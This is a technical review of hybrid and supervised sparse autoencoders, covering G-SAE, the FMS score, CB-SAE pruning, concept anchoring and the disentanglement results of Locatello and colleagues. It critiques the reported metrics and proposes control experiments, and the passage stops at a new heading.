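*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler method to larger models and existing datasets. Monosemanticity means that a latent represents a single concept. The main experiments use Llama-3-8B and three sources of labels: toxic and non-toxic text, Shakespeare's lines with modern versions, and documents labeled for 24 types of private information, such as passwords and phone numbers.

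A G-SAE minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² − (1/C) Σᵢ [yᵢ log zᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − zᵢ)]

where C is the number of concepts, yᵢ is the label for concept i and zᵢ is the value of its latent. Both parts have equal weight. Each concept has its own yes/no loss, so a text can contain several concepts or none, unlike in AlignSAE. If only the whole text has a label, every token gets that label.

| | AlignSAE | G-SAE |
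|---|---|---|
| Label loss | Chooses one relation from a list | Separate yes/no for each concept |
| Loss that separates the halves | Decorrelation | None |
| Answer prediction | Yes | No |
| When labels are added | After 100 epochs without them | From the start, or by finetuning a trained SAE |
| Test of control | Swaps between factual answers | Toxicity, style and privacy of generated text |

The code has 24,576 latents. For each token, a top-k rule keeps 2,048 of them and sets the rest to zero, and a sigmoid then maps the values to between 0 and 1. As written, this doesn't give a sparse code, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The implementation presumably handles the zeroed latents separately. Even so, 2,048 active latents is half the number of dimensions in the activation, which is a lot for an SAE.

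### A score for isolation

Härle and colleagues also introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which uses decision trees to measure how far one latent represents a concept by itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the latent that best separates positive from negative examples with a single threshold, and call its accuracy a₀.
2. Remove that latent, find the best one that remains and call its accuracy a₁. The local score is 2(a₀ − a₁), which is 1 if accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.
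3. Build larger trees that can combine latents, until they are almost perfectly accurate. The global score is 1 minus their average improvement over a₀.
4. Multiply a₀ by the average of the local and global scores.

One publicly available SAE had an a₀ of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. Its combined score was 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or about 0.33. A perfectly isolated concept would score 1.

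A concept scores 0.25 if no latent contains any information about it. All accuracies are then 0.5, so the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because combining latents doesn't help. An unlabelled SAE with the same architecture and training data as the G-SAE averaged 0.27, so its score alone couldn't show whether it spread the concepts across latents or failed to represent them. The trees showed that it spread them, because it needed 41 tree nodes on average to match the accuracy of one G-SAE latent.

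| Concept | Best latent, unlabelled SAE | Concept latent, G-SAE | Next-best latent, G-SAE | FMS, unlabelled SAE | FMS, G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information (average of 24) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The first three columns of numbers are accuracies. The next-best latent's accuracy is calculated from the reported local scores. For each of the 26 concepts, the best detector in the G-SAE was the latent trained for that concept.

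The labels clearly produced better detectors. But with the concept latent removed, the G-SAE's remaining latents still detected each concept about as well as the best latent in the unlabelled SAE. For toxicity and Shakespearean style, the remaining latents were all free latents, but for private information they included other concept latents, such as "last name", which can help detect first names. The labels therefore added a detector without removing the concept from the free latents, so a G-SAE may not help a team that wants to keep known concepts out of the features it discovers.

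Some of this overlap is legitimate. One of the remaining latents fires on words like "shall", which are common in Shakespeare but form a narrower concept than his style. A perfect local score would require latents like this to disappear. Choosing training settings to maximise FMS could therefore remove useful discoveries. Härle and colleagues suggest adding a loss that reduces correlations between latents, which would carry the same risk.

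FMS also requires labels, so it cannot score free latents whose concepts nobody has named. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes a label-free score based on the coherence of the set of inputs that activate a latent, and tests it on SAEs for vision and vision-language models.

### What the labels cost the rest of the code

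Unlike AlignSAE, G-SAE has a published comparison of its whole code with that of a matched control. Härle and colleagues ran G-SAE and the control through SAEBench, a collection of standard tests. The prediction score below measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, with 1 meaning no loss.

| Training data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Prediction score | Absorption fraction |
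|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Unlabelled | 0.328 | 0.814 | 0.338 |
| Toxicity | G-SAE | 0.407 | 0.810 | 0.607 |
| Shakespeare | Unlabelled | 0.351 | 0.604 | 0.425 |
| Shakespeare | G-SAE | 0.350 | 0.692 | 0.416 |
| Private information | Unlabelled | 0.131 | 0.572 | 0.061 |
| Private information | G-SAE | 0.264 | 0.688 | 0.414 |

Härle and colleagues call the two comparable and conclude that the labels don't reduce general performance. The prediction scores support this, but the labels raised the reconstruction error by 24% on the toxicity data and doubled it on the private information data.

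Härle and colleagues mark a higher absorption fraction as better, but a higher fraction would normally mean more absorption. Unless they inverted the score, absorption rose sharply on two of the three datasets, which would be direct evidence that the labels damaged the unreserved latents.

Both SAEs are also poor by general standards because they trained only on the labelled datasets. The public SAE from the earlier example trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text and had a prediction score of 0.991. It also scored 0.42 on FMS for toxicity without any labels, above the G-SAE's 0.37. Some of the G-SAE's advantage over its control therefore comes from the control's weakness, and a team should check a good existing SAE before training a hybrid from scratch.

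### Steering with a G-SAE

Härle and colleagues steer the model by scaling a concept latent's decoder vector to the length of the activation, multiplying it by a chosen strength, and adding it to or subtracting it from the activation. The success score averages a rating for the concept with a language model's rating of the text. For privacy, the concept rating is the reduction in privacy violations.

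| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespearean | Both | Fewer privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vectors | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unlabelled SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The G-SAE had a clear advantage over difference vectors on Shakespearean style and privacy, almost none on toxicity, and none when steering two concepts together. The difference vectors used between 20 and 192 samples, while the G-SAE trained on the full datasets for 100 epochs. The comparison would be fairer if both methods used the same number of labels. Still, these are practical tasks in ordinary text, and AlignSAE has no comparable results.

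### Adding labels to a trained SAE

Härle and colleagues also finetuned the public SAE with labels, which resembles AlignSAE's two stages but starts from an SAE that already works well.

| Concept | Stage | Reconstruction error | Prediction score | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean style | Before labels | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | After 100 epochs | 0.003 | 0.977 | 0.46 |
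| Toxicity | Before labels | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.42 |
| Toxicity | After 100 epochs | 0.003 | 0.976 | 0.49 |
| Private information | Before labels | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.24 |
| Private information | After 25 epochs | 0.005 | 0.950 | 0.31 |
| Private information | After 100 epochs | 0.008 | 0.897 | 0.33 |

For the two single concepts, isolation improved with little degradation. With 24 types of private information, the reconstruction error quadrupled and the shortfall in the prediction score grew from 0.009 to 0.103. Most of the improvement in FMS came in the first 25 epochs, with about half the degradation, so stopping early would have been better.

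The damage may come from the finetuning data rather than the labels. Finetuning on a narrow dataset can make an SAE worse on general text even without labels, and documents full of passwords and phone numbers are especially unlike ordinary text. Finetuning the same SAE on the same documents without the label loss would separate the two effects, but Härle and colleagues don't report that control.

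## Pruning a trained autoencoder and adding a concept module

Finetuning an SAE with labels can change any of its latents, including ones unrelated to the labels. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this in their concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE) by freezing the free latents before they train any concept latents. However, they first delete more than half of the SAE's latents, so the effect on discovery depends mostly on which ones they delete.

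### Scoring and pruning the latents

The main experiment starts with the SAE with 65,536 latents trained on CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, takes its visual input from that encoder, so editing the SAE's latents can change LLaVA's answers. Each latent gets separate scores for interpretability and steerability.

The interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, which finds the name on a given list that best fits a latent. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) define the fit in *CLIP-Dissect* as roughly

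log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where t is a name and B is the set of images that activate the latent strongly. The first term is high when CLIP thinks the name fits those images. The second lowers the score of names that fit most images anyway. A latent's score is the value for its best name.

To measure steerability, the researchers give LLaVA a blank white image and ask it to say in exactly one word what the image shows. They set one latent to a high value, pass the SAE's reconstruction on to LLaVA, and score how close the answer is in meaning to the latent's assigned name. For a latent named "dishwasher", LLaVA answered "dishwasher". For one named "rubble", it answered "shadow". The low score for "rubble" could mean that the latent steers badly, or that it represents shadows and CLIP-Dissect gave it the wrong name.

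Kulkarni and colleagues then add the two scores, keep the 30,000 latents with the highest totals, and delete the encoder rows and decoder vectors of the other 35,536.

They also divide the latents into four groups, counting a score as high if it is above average. The table includes two other systems: a version of LLaVA that uses the DINOv2 encoder, and UnCLIP, which generates a new image from CLIP's encoding of another.

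| Interpretability | Steerability | LLaVA, CLIP | LLaVA, CLIP, null baseline | LLaVA, DINOv2 | UnCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 36.26% | 17.86% | 33.07% | 30.84% |
| High | Low | 19.87% | 9.58% | 23.35% | 14.53% |
| Low | High | 25.03% | 43.42% | 23.75% | 42.76% |
| High | High | 18.84% | 29.14% | 19.82% | 11.88% |

The average latent score is a poor threshold for judging an SAE, because some latents fall below average however good they all are. The null baseline instead sets the steerability threshold at 0.173, the average steerability of CLIP's own neurons at the same layer. This raises the share of latents that are high on both scores from 18.84% to 29.14%, though the interpretability threshold is still the latents' average.

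Interpretability and steerability scores are almost unrelated. In the first LLaVA column, 39% of latents are high on interpretability and 44% on steerability, so about 17% would be high on both if the two were independent.

Pruning retained 30,000 latents, but only 12,348 latents are above average on both scores. If the pruning used the same scores, at least 17,652 of the retained latents are below average on one or both. An article by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where four of the researchers work, suggests instead that only latents high on both scores survive pruning.

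### Training the concept module

The concept module is a linear encoder E_c and a linear decoder D_c, with one latent per named concept. The full hybrid computes

z_free = σ(E_r(h − b))

c = E_c(h − b)

ĥ = D_r z_free + D_c top₅(c) + b

where E_r and D_r are what remains of the original SAE. The top₅ function keeps the five largest concept values and sets the rest to zero. It applies only to the reconstruction, so the encoder can still detect more than five concepts in an image.

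| Objective | What it compares | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | h and ĥ | E_c and D_c |
| Interpretability | c and CLIP's scores for each name | E_c |
| Steerability | E_c(ĥ − b) and the same CLIP scores | D_c |

Training alternates between the three objectives, each with its own optimiser, so they don't have to be weighted against each other. It takes 110,000 steps on a single GPU.

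The cyclic steerability objective feeds the reconstruction back into the concept encoder and checks whether the encoder still finds the right concepts. Updating only the decoder prevents the encoder from becoming a worse detector to satisfy this objective.

**The cyclic objective never edits a concept.** It uses reconstructions of ordinary images, and the retained latents also contribute to these. If they already reconstruct a concept well, the encoder will detect it in ĥ whatever the concept latent's decoder vector is. Different directions can also produce the same encoder output. In the earlier numerical example, the row (0, 1.25) gives 1 for both the property's true direction, (−0.6, 0.8), and (0, 0.8). Both would satisfy the objective, but only the first moves the activation as the property does. In practice, adding the objective raised steerability by 2.9%.

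**Pruning determines what the concept latents learn to reconstruct.** They train on whatever the retained latents don't reconstruct, which includes everything the deleted latents used to reconstruct. In the earlier example, the activation is h = c·u + s·v, where c is a named concept, s is an unnamed property, and their correlation is 0.6. If the retained latents reconstruct c·u and pruning has deleted the latent for s, the remainder is s·v, and the least-squares decoder vector for the concept latent is 0.6v. Raising this latent would add the deleted property and none of the named concept. The cyclic objective wouldn't penalize this, because the retained latents already supply c·u.

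This could happen to concepts that the SAE represents under another name. It clearly doesn't happen to all of them, since in the published examples the concept latents for "face" and "trees" made LLaVA answer with those words. But the latent for "canine" produced "computer", and the one for "paper clip" produced "pole".

**Freezing the weights doesn't fully preserve the behavior of the retained latents either.** Under a top-k rule, whether a latent activates depends on the values of the others, so deleting some can make others fire more often. This may have happened when Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the method on a top-k SAE in which 52,965 latents were dead (never activated). The other 12,571 were live, so a hybrid that keeps 30,000 must include at least 17,429 of the dead ones, but the finished hybrid had no dead latents. Either pruning made them active or the two counts defined "dead"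 differently.

### Results on LLaVA and UnCLIP

The researchers measured steering in two ways. In the unit-vector test, they set one latent to 50 and the others to 0. In the white-image test, the other latents kept the values they have for a blank image. For UnCLIP, they compared the generated image with the 16 images that activate the latent most, so this version of the score doesn't depend on the latent's name. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, doesn't depend on the name either. Each cell shows the result for the ordinary SAE, then the hybrid.

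| Steered model | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Unit vector | White image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA, DINOv2 | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

The hybrid scores higher everywhere, but the steering gains outside the first row are small. The abstract gives an average steering gain of 14.5%, which includes 14.0% for the DINOv2 model. That model's two gains are about 7.3% and 6.8%, so 14.0% is their sum, not their average. Correcting this lowers the overall gain to about 12.2%.

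Separating the latents by type shows where the first row's improvement comes from.

| Latents | CLIP-Dissect | Unit vector | White image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Concept | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole hybrid | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Most of the increase in interpretability comes from pruning. Pruning also accounts for all of the increase in steerability, because the retained latents alone steer slightly better than the whole hybrid. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the scores kept rising as they retained fewer latents, so one cannot tell from the average scores when pruning has gone too far.

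The concept latents have the highest interpretability score. They steer better than the average latent in the original SAE, but less well than the retained latents.

### A version without the SAE

The concept module trained without an SAE scored 0.308 on interpretability, 0.238 on unit-vector steering and 0.232 on white-image steering. The hybrid's average is lower on interpretability and higher on steering, as expected from adding 30,000 latents selected partly for steerability.

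A more useful comparison is with the hybrid's concept latents alone, which scored 0.323, 0.231 and 0.219. Named concepts didn't steer better alongside free latents, and may have steered slightly worse. But the two versions cover different concepts, so this doesn't establish that the free half interferes. A clean test would train both versions on the same list and compare them concept by concept.

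### Pruning scores, reconstruction and the choice of k

Kulkarni and colleagues also pruned by each score separately. To measure reconstruction, they replaced CLIP's activations with the reconstructed ones and recorded how often CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs correctly.

| Pruning score | ImageNet accuracy | CLIP-Dissect | Unit vector | White image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning (ordinary SAE) | 74.07% | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
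| Interpretability | 73.39% | 0.233 | 0.216 | 0.220 |
| Steerability | 70.99% | 0.167 | 0.288 | 0.269 |
| Both | 73.78% | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Pruning by both scores lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points. This shows that the hybrid preserves most of the information needed to tell ImageNet's categories apart. It is weaker evidence about information that doesn't affect the category, such as lighting or the age of a photograph. The SAE and many of the concept names were also tailored to ImageNet. The finished hybrid's squared reconstruction error would be a broader measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

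In the table, pruning by both scores gave a higher average interpretability (0.244) than keeping the 30,000 most interpretable latents (0.233). This is odd, because keeping the most interpretable latents should give the highest possible average. The concept latents could explain the difference only if their average fell from 0.323 to about 0.16. More likely, the scores used for pruning differed from those used for evaluation, perhaps because they came from another list of names.

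Accuracy rises with k, the number of concept latents allowed into the reconstruction, and is already close to the ordinary SAE's when k is 3 to 5. Steering with the concept latents improves at first but gets worse when k exceeds 30, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to competition from the other active concepts. At every k, the concept latents steered better than the discarded latents and worse than the retained ones. Comparing these results with the pruned SAE alone, where k is 0, would show how much of the lost accuracy the concept latents restore.

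### Features that the list doesn't name

If a latent responds consistently to something that isn't on the list of names, CLIP-Dissect gives it the closest name available, which lowers its interpretability score. Its steerability score also falls, because LLaVA's answer is compared with that wrong name. For example, a latent that responds consistently to sea lions might be named "beach". If raising its activation makes LLaVA answer "seal", the latent has steered the model correctly but still gets a low steerability score.

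Oikarinen and Weng's results show how much the list matters. They tested CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron detects one known category, and measured how similar the chosen names were to the true ones, with 1 meaning identical. For the same neurons, the similarity was 0.97 when the list contained the category names, 0.53 with 20,000 common English words and 0.42 with the Broden list.

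CLIP-Dissect also makes mistakes unrelated to missing names. When Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 random neurons, they judged the description a good match for 65.5%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested WPMI, a score closely related to CLIP-Dissect's, by randomly doubling the number of inputs labelled as containing a neuron's true concept. A reliable score should fall when the concept becomes too broad, but WPMI fell noticeably for only 59% of neurons. Plain correlation between activations and labels did so for 99.9%, so it may be a better basis for pruning.

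Kulkarni and colleagues' own measurements seem to contradict their description of the latents that are low on both scores as largely inactive. Only 4 latents in the SAE were dead, and switching off a latent from this group raised the reconstruction error more than switching off one from any other group.

| Interpretability | Steerability | Average rise in error when one latent is off |
|---|---|---|
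| Low | Low | 0.000016 |
| High | Low | 0.0000014 |
| Low | High | 0.000011 |
| High | High | 0.0000039 |

If we multiply each group's average by its size, latents with low interpretability account for about 89% of the total, although they make up 61% of the SAE. This estimate is rough because latents can overlap or substitute for one another. A large contribution also doesn't prove that a latent is meaningful, since one that mixes ten unrelated features could contribute a lot.

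Some hard-to-name latents have a function. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) study latents in language models that fire so often that they look like training errors. They identify groups that track a token's position, its part of speech or the model's uncertainty about the next word. A list of objects would miss all of these, along with many of the more specific features that Peng and colleagues present as typical SAE discoveries, such as criticism of Congress for failing to act.

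### The case for pruning

A feature hardly counts as a discovery if nobody can describe or use it. Someone exploring the SAE would have to sort through 35,536 more latents, most of which might be unclear mixtures of concepts. In the Livermore article, Vivek Narayanaswamy, one of the researchers, says that the concepts an SAE finds are often incomplete or not directly relevant to the user's problem.

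The monosemanticity scores provide some support, since their average rose from 0.517 to 0.556 even though the pruning didn't use them. If the concept latents score about the same as the retained ones, the discarded latents must average about 0.48. They are therefore less coherent on a measure that doesn't depend on a list, but it is hard to judge how much less without knowing what randomly grouped images would score.

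*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that pruning a trained SAE to 25% sparsity reduced reconstruction quality only modestly. This supports the claim that SAEs contain redundancy. It doesn't support using a word list to find that redundancy, because the method removes weights without regard to what the latents mean.

Relevance is hard to judge in advance because it depends on the task. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the steerability of 1,329 concepts that had concept latents in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP hybrids, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two. The two systems use different versions of CLIP and different steering scores, which probably lowers the correlation. Still, a latent deleted because it didn't steer LLaVA might have been useful in another model.

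Pruning removed every matching latent even for about a quarter of the listed concepts that CLIP-Dissect had found. Concept latents can replace these because the concepts' names are known, but nothing replaces a pruned feature that has no name.

A team could instead hide low-scoring latents from users but keep them in the reconstruction, so that users have fewer latents to review. But the SAE would then leave less for the concept latents to reconstruct, and their decoder vectors might become too weak for steering. If so, the team could delete only the latents that match a concept it is about to add.

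### Testing what pruning removes

Leaving known concepts off the list would show whether pruning removes poor latents or merely unnamed ones. A team could take 200 concepts with human labels, such as vehicles and musical instruments, and use the labels to find the best latent for each in the original SAE. It would then prune that SAE once with all 200 names on the list and once without those names or their synonyms, and count how many of the 200 latents survive each time. Random pruning would keep about 46% of them.

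Suppose 85% of the latents survive pruning when their names are on the list. If about 85% also survive when the names are hidden, the scores can identify meaningful latents without their names, and the deleted latents probably matter little. If survival falls to 46% or lower, the list is protecting only what it names, and pruning would delete features that nobody has thought of at a similarly high rate. The team should also check whether another surviving latent detects the hidden concept equally well, since deleting a duplicate loses little.

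This test covers only concepts that people have already labelled. To check for others, the team could mix random samples of deleted and retained latents. People would describe each latent in their own words after seeing images from across its whole range of activation, and a second group would use the descriptions to predict which new images activate it. As a baseline, the team could shuffle some latents' activations across the images before people describe them. If the second group predicts no better from descriptions of deleted latents than from descriptions of shuffled ones, pruning removed little that anyone could have discovered.

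## Fixing where concepts sit before training

A hybrid SAE can reserve its first latent for any concept, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. That latent's decoder vector is much more constrained, because it has to fit the activations of an already trained network. Researchers who train the network themselves can choose a concept's direction beforehand and train the network to use it, so nobody has to search for it later.

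Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using small autoencoders that reconstruct colours. "Sparse" refers to the labels, which cover less than 0.1% of training examples for each anchored concept. Like a hybrid SAE, the model has both named concepts and ones that organise themselves, but its code isn't sparse.

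### Pulling labelled examples towards an anchor

The encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector of four or five numbers, then scales that vector to length one. Every code z therefore lies on a sphere, and only its direction carries information. Training adds some of the following terms to the reconstruction loss:

| Term | Formula | Examples it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | All |
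| Anchor | 1 − z · v | Labelled |
| Subspace | Sum of squares of z outside the concept's dimensions | Labelled |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, z · v) | All |
| Anti-subspace | Sum of squares of z inside the reserved dimensions | All |

The separation term keeps codes from bunching together. Because of the high power, it mainly affects near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, while a pair at 0.9 adds only 0.00003. The anchor term pulls labelled examples towards a chosen direction v. The subspace term confines them to chosen dimensions, which suits concepts such as hue that form a circle. The last two terms clear a region for a concept by pushing all examples away from it, so they need no labels.

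The main experiments anchor "red" to the first dimension. The labels are deliberately noisy. Pure red gets the label only 8% of the time, and the less red a colour is, the less often it gets the label. Some versions also confine vivid colours to the first two dimensions, where the hues formed a colour wheel.

Fraser and Wielopolski argue for anchoring during training because networks become harder to reshape later, whereas AlignSAE adds its labels after a first stage of training without them. Fraser and Wielopolski didn't compare the two orders. They found no fixed weights for the loss terms that worked well, so they had to vary the weights during training, using schedules they tuned by hand while watching the codes move. This tuning would be much harder with thousands of dimensions.

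### Suppression and permanent ablation

Suppression removes the part of a code that lies along the anchor while the model is running:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

It doesn't change the weights, so a user can turn it off. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to or read from the anchored dimension.

Suppression removes a concept's component after the model scales the code to length one, while ablation removes it before. Suppose the code for a red is (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0). Suppression leaves (0, 0.28, 0, 0), a weak signal, so the decoder's output depends mostly on its biases. In the published example, reds came out dark grey. With ablation, the model scales what remains up to (0, 1, 0, 0), a full-strength code for some other colour.

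The table shows how much the edits raised the squared reconstruction error for red and for cyan, its opposite. The error was 0.00 for both before the edits, and it stayed at 0.00 for lime, purple, black, grey and white.

| Version | Red, suppressed | Cyan, suppressed | Red, ablated | Cyan, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and vivid colours anchored | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Only red anchored | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
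| Red anchored, other colours repelled | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Attraction alone was enough for suppression but not for ablation, because cyan used the negative half of red's dimension. Repelling all colours from that dimension, and from the direction opposite red, fixed this. The main text's suppression formula, given above, should damage cyan too, since it removes both positive and negative components. A version in the appendix leaves negative components unchanged, and the results fit that version better.

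Fraser and Wielopolski compare the errors for red with "theoretical bounds" of 0.25 for suppression and 0.33 for ablation. An error of 0.25 is expected from a model that outputs medium grey, and 0.33 from one that outputs a random colour. These are predictions rather than bounds, since a model that turned red into cyan would have an error of 1. The measured errors show that red is gone, but not that the output is neutral or random.

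The first and third rows each come from the most selective of the best models in 60 training runs. Selectivity means how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error after the edit, measured by R². Suppression was reliable, with an average R² of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Ablation with repulsion averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the result of a single run could be much worse than the one in the table. Picking the best run also required knowing how similar each test colour was to red. A formula gives this similarity for colours, but measuring similarity to a concept like deception would take many more labels than training did.

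### How far the colour experiments generalise

The networks are tiny. The version without repulsion has 263 parameters and the one with repulsion has 408, including weights and biases, as calculated from the published layer sizes.

The label percentage can also mislead, because the training examples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours. Each network saw 96,064 examples, of which about 83 had the "red" label. The published labelling formula implies that these labels fell on about 30 different colours, or 6% of the grid. For data that rarely repeats, the count of 83 may be a better guide than the percentage, although Fraser and Wielopolski expect more complex concepts to need a larger share of labels.

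More importantly for a hybrid, the anchored concept didn't take up space that other concepts needed. A colour has three degrees of freedom, and so does a point on a sphere in four dimensions. The version with repulsion used five dimensions, so the other four could still represent every colour. A language model in superposition has no spare dimensions. The reported experiments also don't include an unanchored network, so they show that anchored networks can reconstruct colours almost perfectly, but not whether anchoring changed what the network learned in the other dimensions.

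Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that in transformers, residual connections, which carry information past a layer, might let a concept bypass its anchor, and that many anchored concepts might compete with one another. Even after a successful ablation, unusually short codes could reveal what someone had removed. In the example above, the remaining code for red has a length of only 0.28 before scaling.

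### Why placing a concept takes labels

Only the anchor term ties red to the first dimension. The separation term depends only on the angles between codes, so rotating all the codes together leaves it unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation. Similarly, two latents in an unsupervised SAE can swap places, along with their encoder rows and decoder vectors, without affecting the loss. Putting "birth city" in a particular latent therefore requires labels or some other outside information.

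It is less obvious whether unsupervised training can find the right directions at all, whatever their order. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it can't without assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose two independent properties z₁ and z₂ both follow the standard normal distribution. Then

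u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and normal. Any dataset generated from the z's could equally have come from the u's, but a latent that tracks u₁ mixes both original properties. The theorem extends this to any set of independent properties with a probability density, using curved transformations where a rotation wouldn't work. More data doesn't help, because both explanations predict exactly the same data.

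Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods. Random seeds and tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that makes some solutions more likely, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges.

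Sparsity is one such structure. Suppose two independent properties are each present with strength 1 in 10% of inputs. With one latent for each property, the average L1 penalty is proportional to 0.20. If we allow negative latents for simplicity, the rotated pair u₁ and u₂ would reconstruct the data just as well, but the average penalty would rise to 0.27, so training favors the original properties. The SAE's linear decoder also rules out the curved transformations in the general proof.

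**Sparsity favours the description with the lowest penalty, which may not be the one a person would name.** Suppose the same properties appear together in 10% of inputs and each appears alone in 2%. The penalty is now 0.24 for the original pair and 0.20 for the rotated pair, so it favours mixing the properties. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't mean that unsupervised SAEs must fail, but sparsity doesn't guarantee that they find the intended concepts.

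### What a few labels can do

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models to see how many labels would help. They used four datasets of images whose properties, such as object type, were fully known, and labelled only 100 or 1,000 images. The 100 labelled images made up 0.5% of the smallest dataset and 0.01% of the largest.

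The experiments tested two uses for the labels: picking the best of many models trained without labels, and adding a label loss during training. Each trial compared the methods on a randomly chosen dataset and measure of disentanglement.

| Labels on 100 images | Trials won by training with labels |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values | 64.8% |
| 10% chance of a random value | 67.5% |
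| Only two properties labelled | 50.0% |

Training with labels usually worked better than training without them, even when the labels were imprecise. Models trained on the labels alone did worse than those that also used unlabelled images, so the unlabelled data helped too.

The last row is closest to a hybrid, which has labels for only some of the concepts. In that row, training with 100 labels was no better than using them to choose a model, but training with 1,000 labels did better in 62.6% of trials. Locatello and colleagues describe separating a few labelled properties from everything else as a different problem, one that existing scores aren't designed for. Their results still suggest a simple baseline for a hybrid, which is to train several unsupervised SAEs with different seeds and settings, then use the labels to choose the one whose latents best match the named concepts.

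### Defining the whole dictionary in advance

A team could name every latent in an SAE, leaving none free to discover features as an unsupervised SAE does. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. The researchers built roughly 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a gun". They then trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompts' embeddings, the vectors that guide the image generator.

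Each attribute has a block of ten numbers in the code. The block is zero when the prompt lacks the attribute, and otherwise holds learned values that are the same for every prompt with that attribute. Training adjusts these values and the decoder together. It needs no sparsity penalty, and it needs no encoder because the labels already determine which blocks are active. Training took about 12 minutes on one GPU.

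This model is simpler than it looks. Because a block always has the same values and the decoder is linear, each attribute k contributes one fixed vector u_k, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = sum of u_k over the attributes in the prompt

This is linear regression on yes/no labels. One number per attribute could produce the same reconstructions as ten, so larger blocks wouldn't give the finer separation El Harzli and colleagues hope for unless the values could vary between prompts.

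To test whether attributes combine correctly, the researchers left some combinations out of the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain settings. They then changed brown hair to blond in prompts about blue-eyed characters in those settings. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. Stable Diffusion was very likely trained on images of blond people with blue eyes, so the test shows that the embeddings add up well enough for this edit, not that the image generator can draw a new combination. The edits sometimes altered other parts of the image, and El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case.

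Removing an attribute is less well defined than swapping one. If every training prompt names one held object and one place, adding the same vector to all the object vectors and subtracting it from all the place vectors would leave every reconstruction unchanged. It would not change the effect of swapping one object for another either, but it would change the result of removing "gun" without replacing it. Including training prompts with no object would remove this ambiguity.

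**Because every concept is named in advance, the model can't reveal new ones**, which El Harzli and colleagues list as a limitation. As in *Concept-SAE*, an unlisted property can distort the vector of an attribute it often accompanies. But here the rest of the property becomes reconstruction error, because there is no free latent to represent it. The decoder alone also can't encode a new prompt. El Harzli and colleagues propose an optional encoder, but its output passes through a mask built from the labels, so someone would still have to label a new prompt's attributes.

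### Steerling-8B

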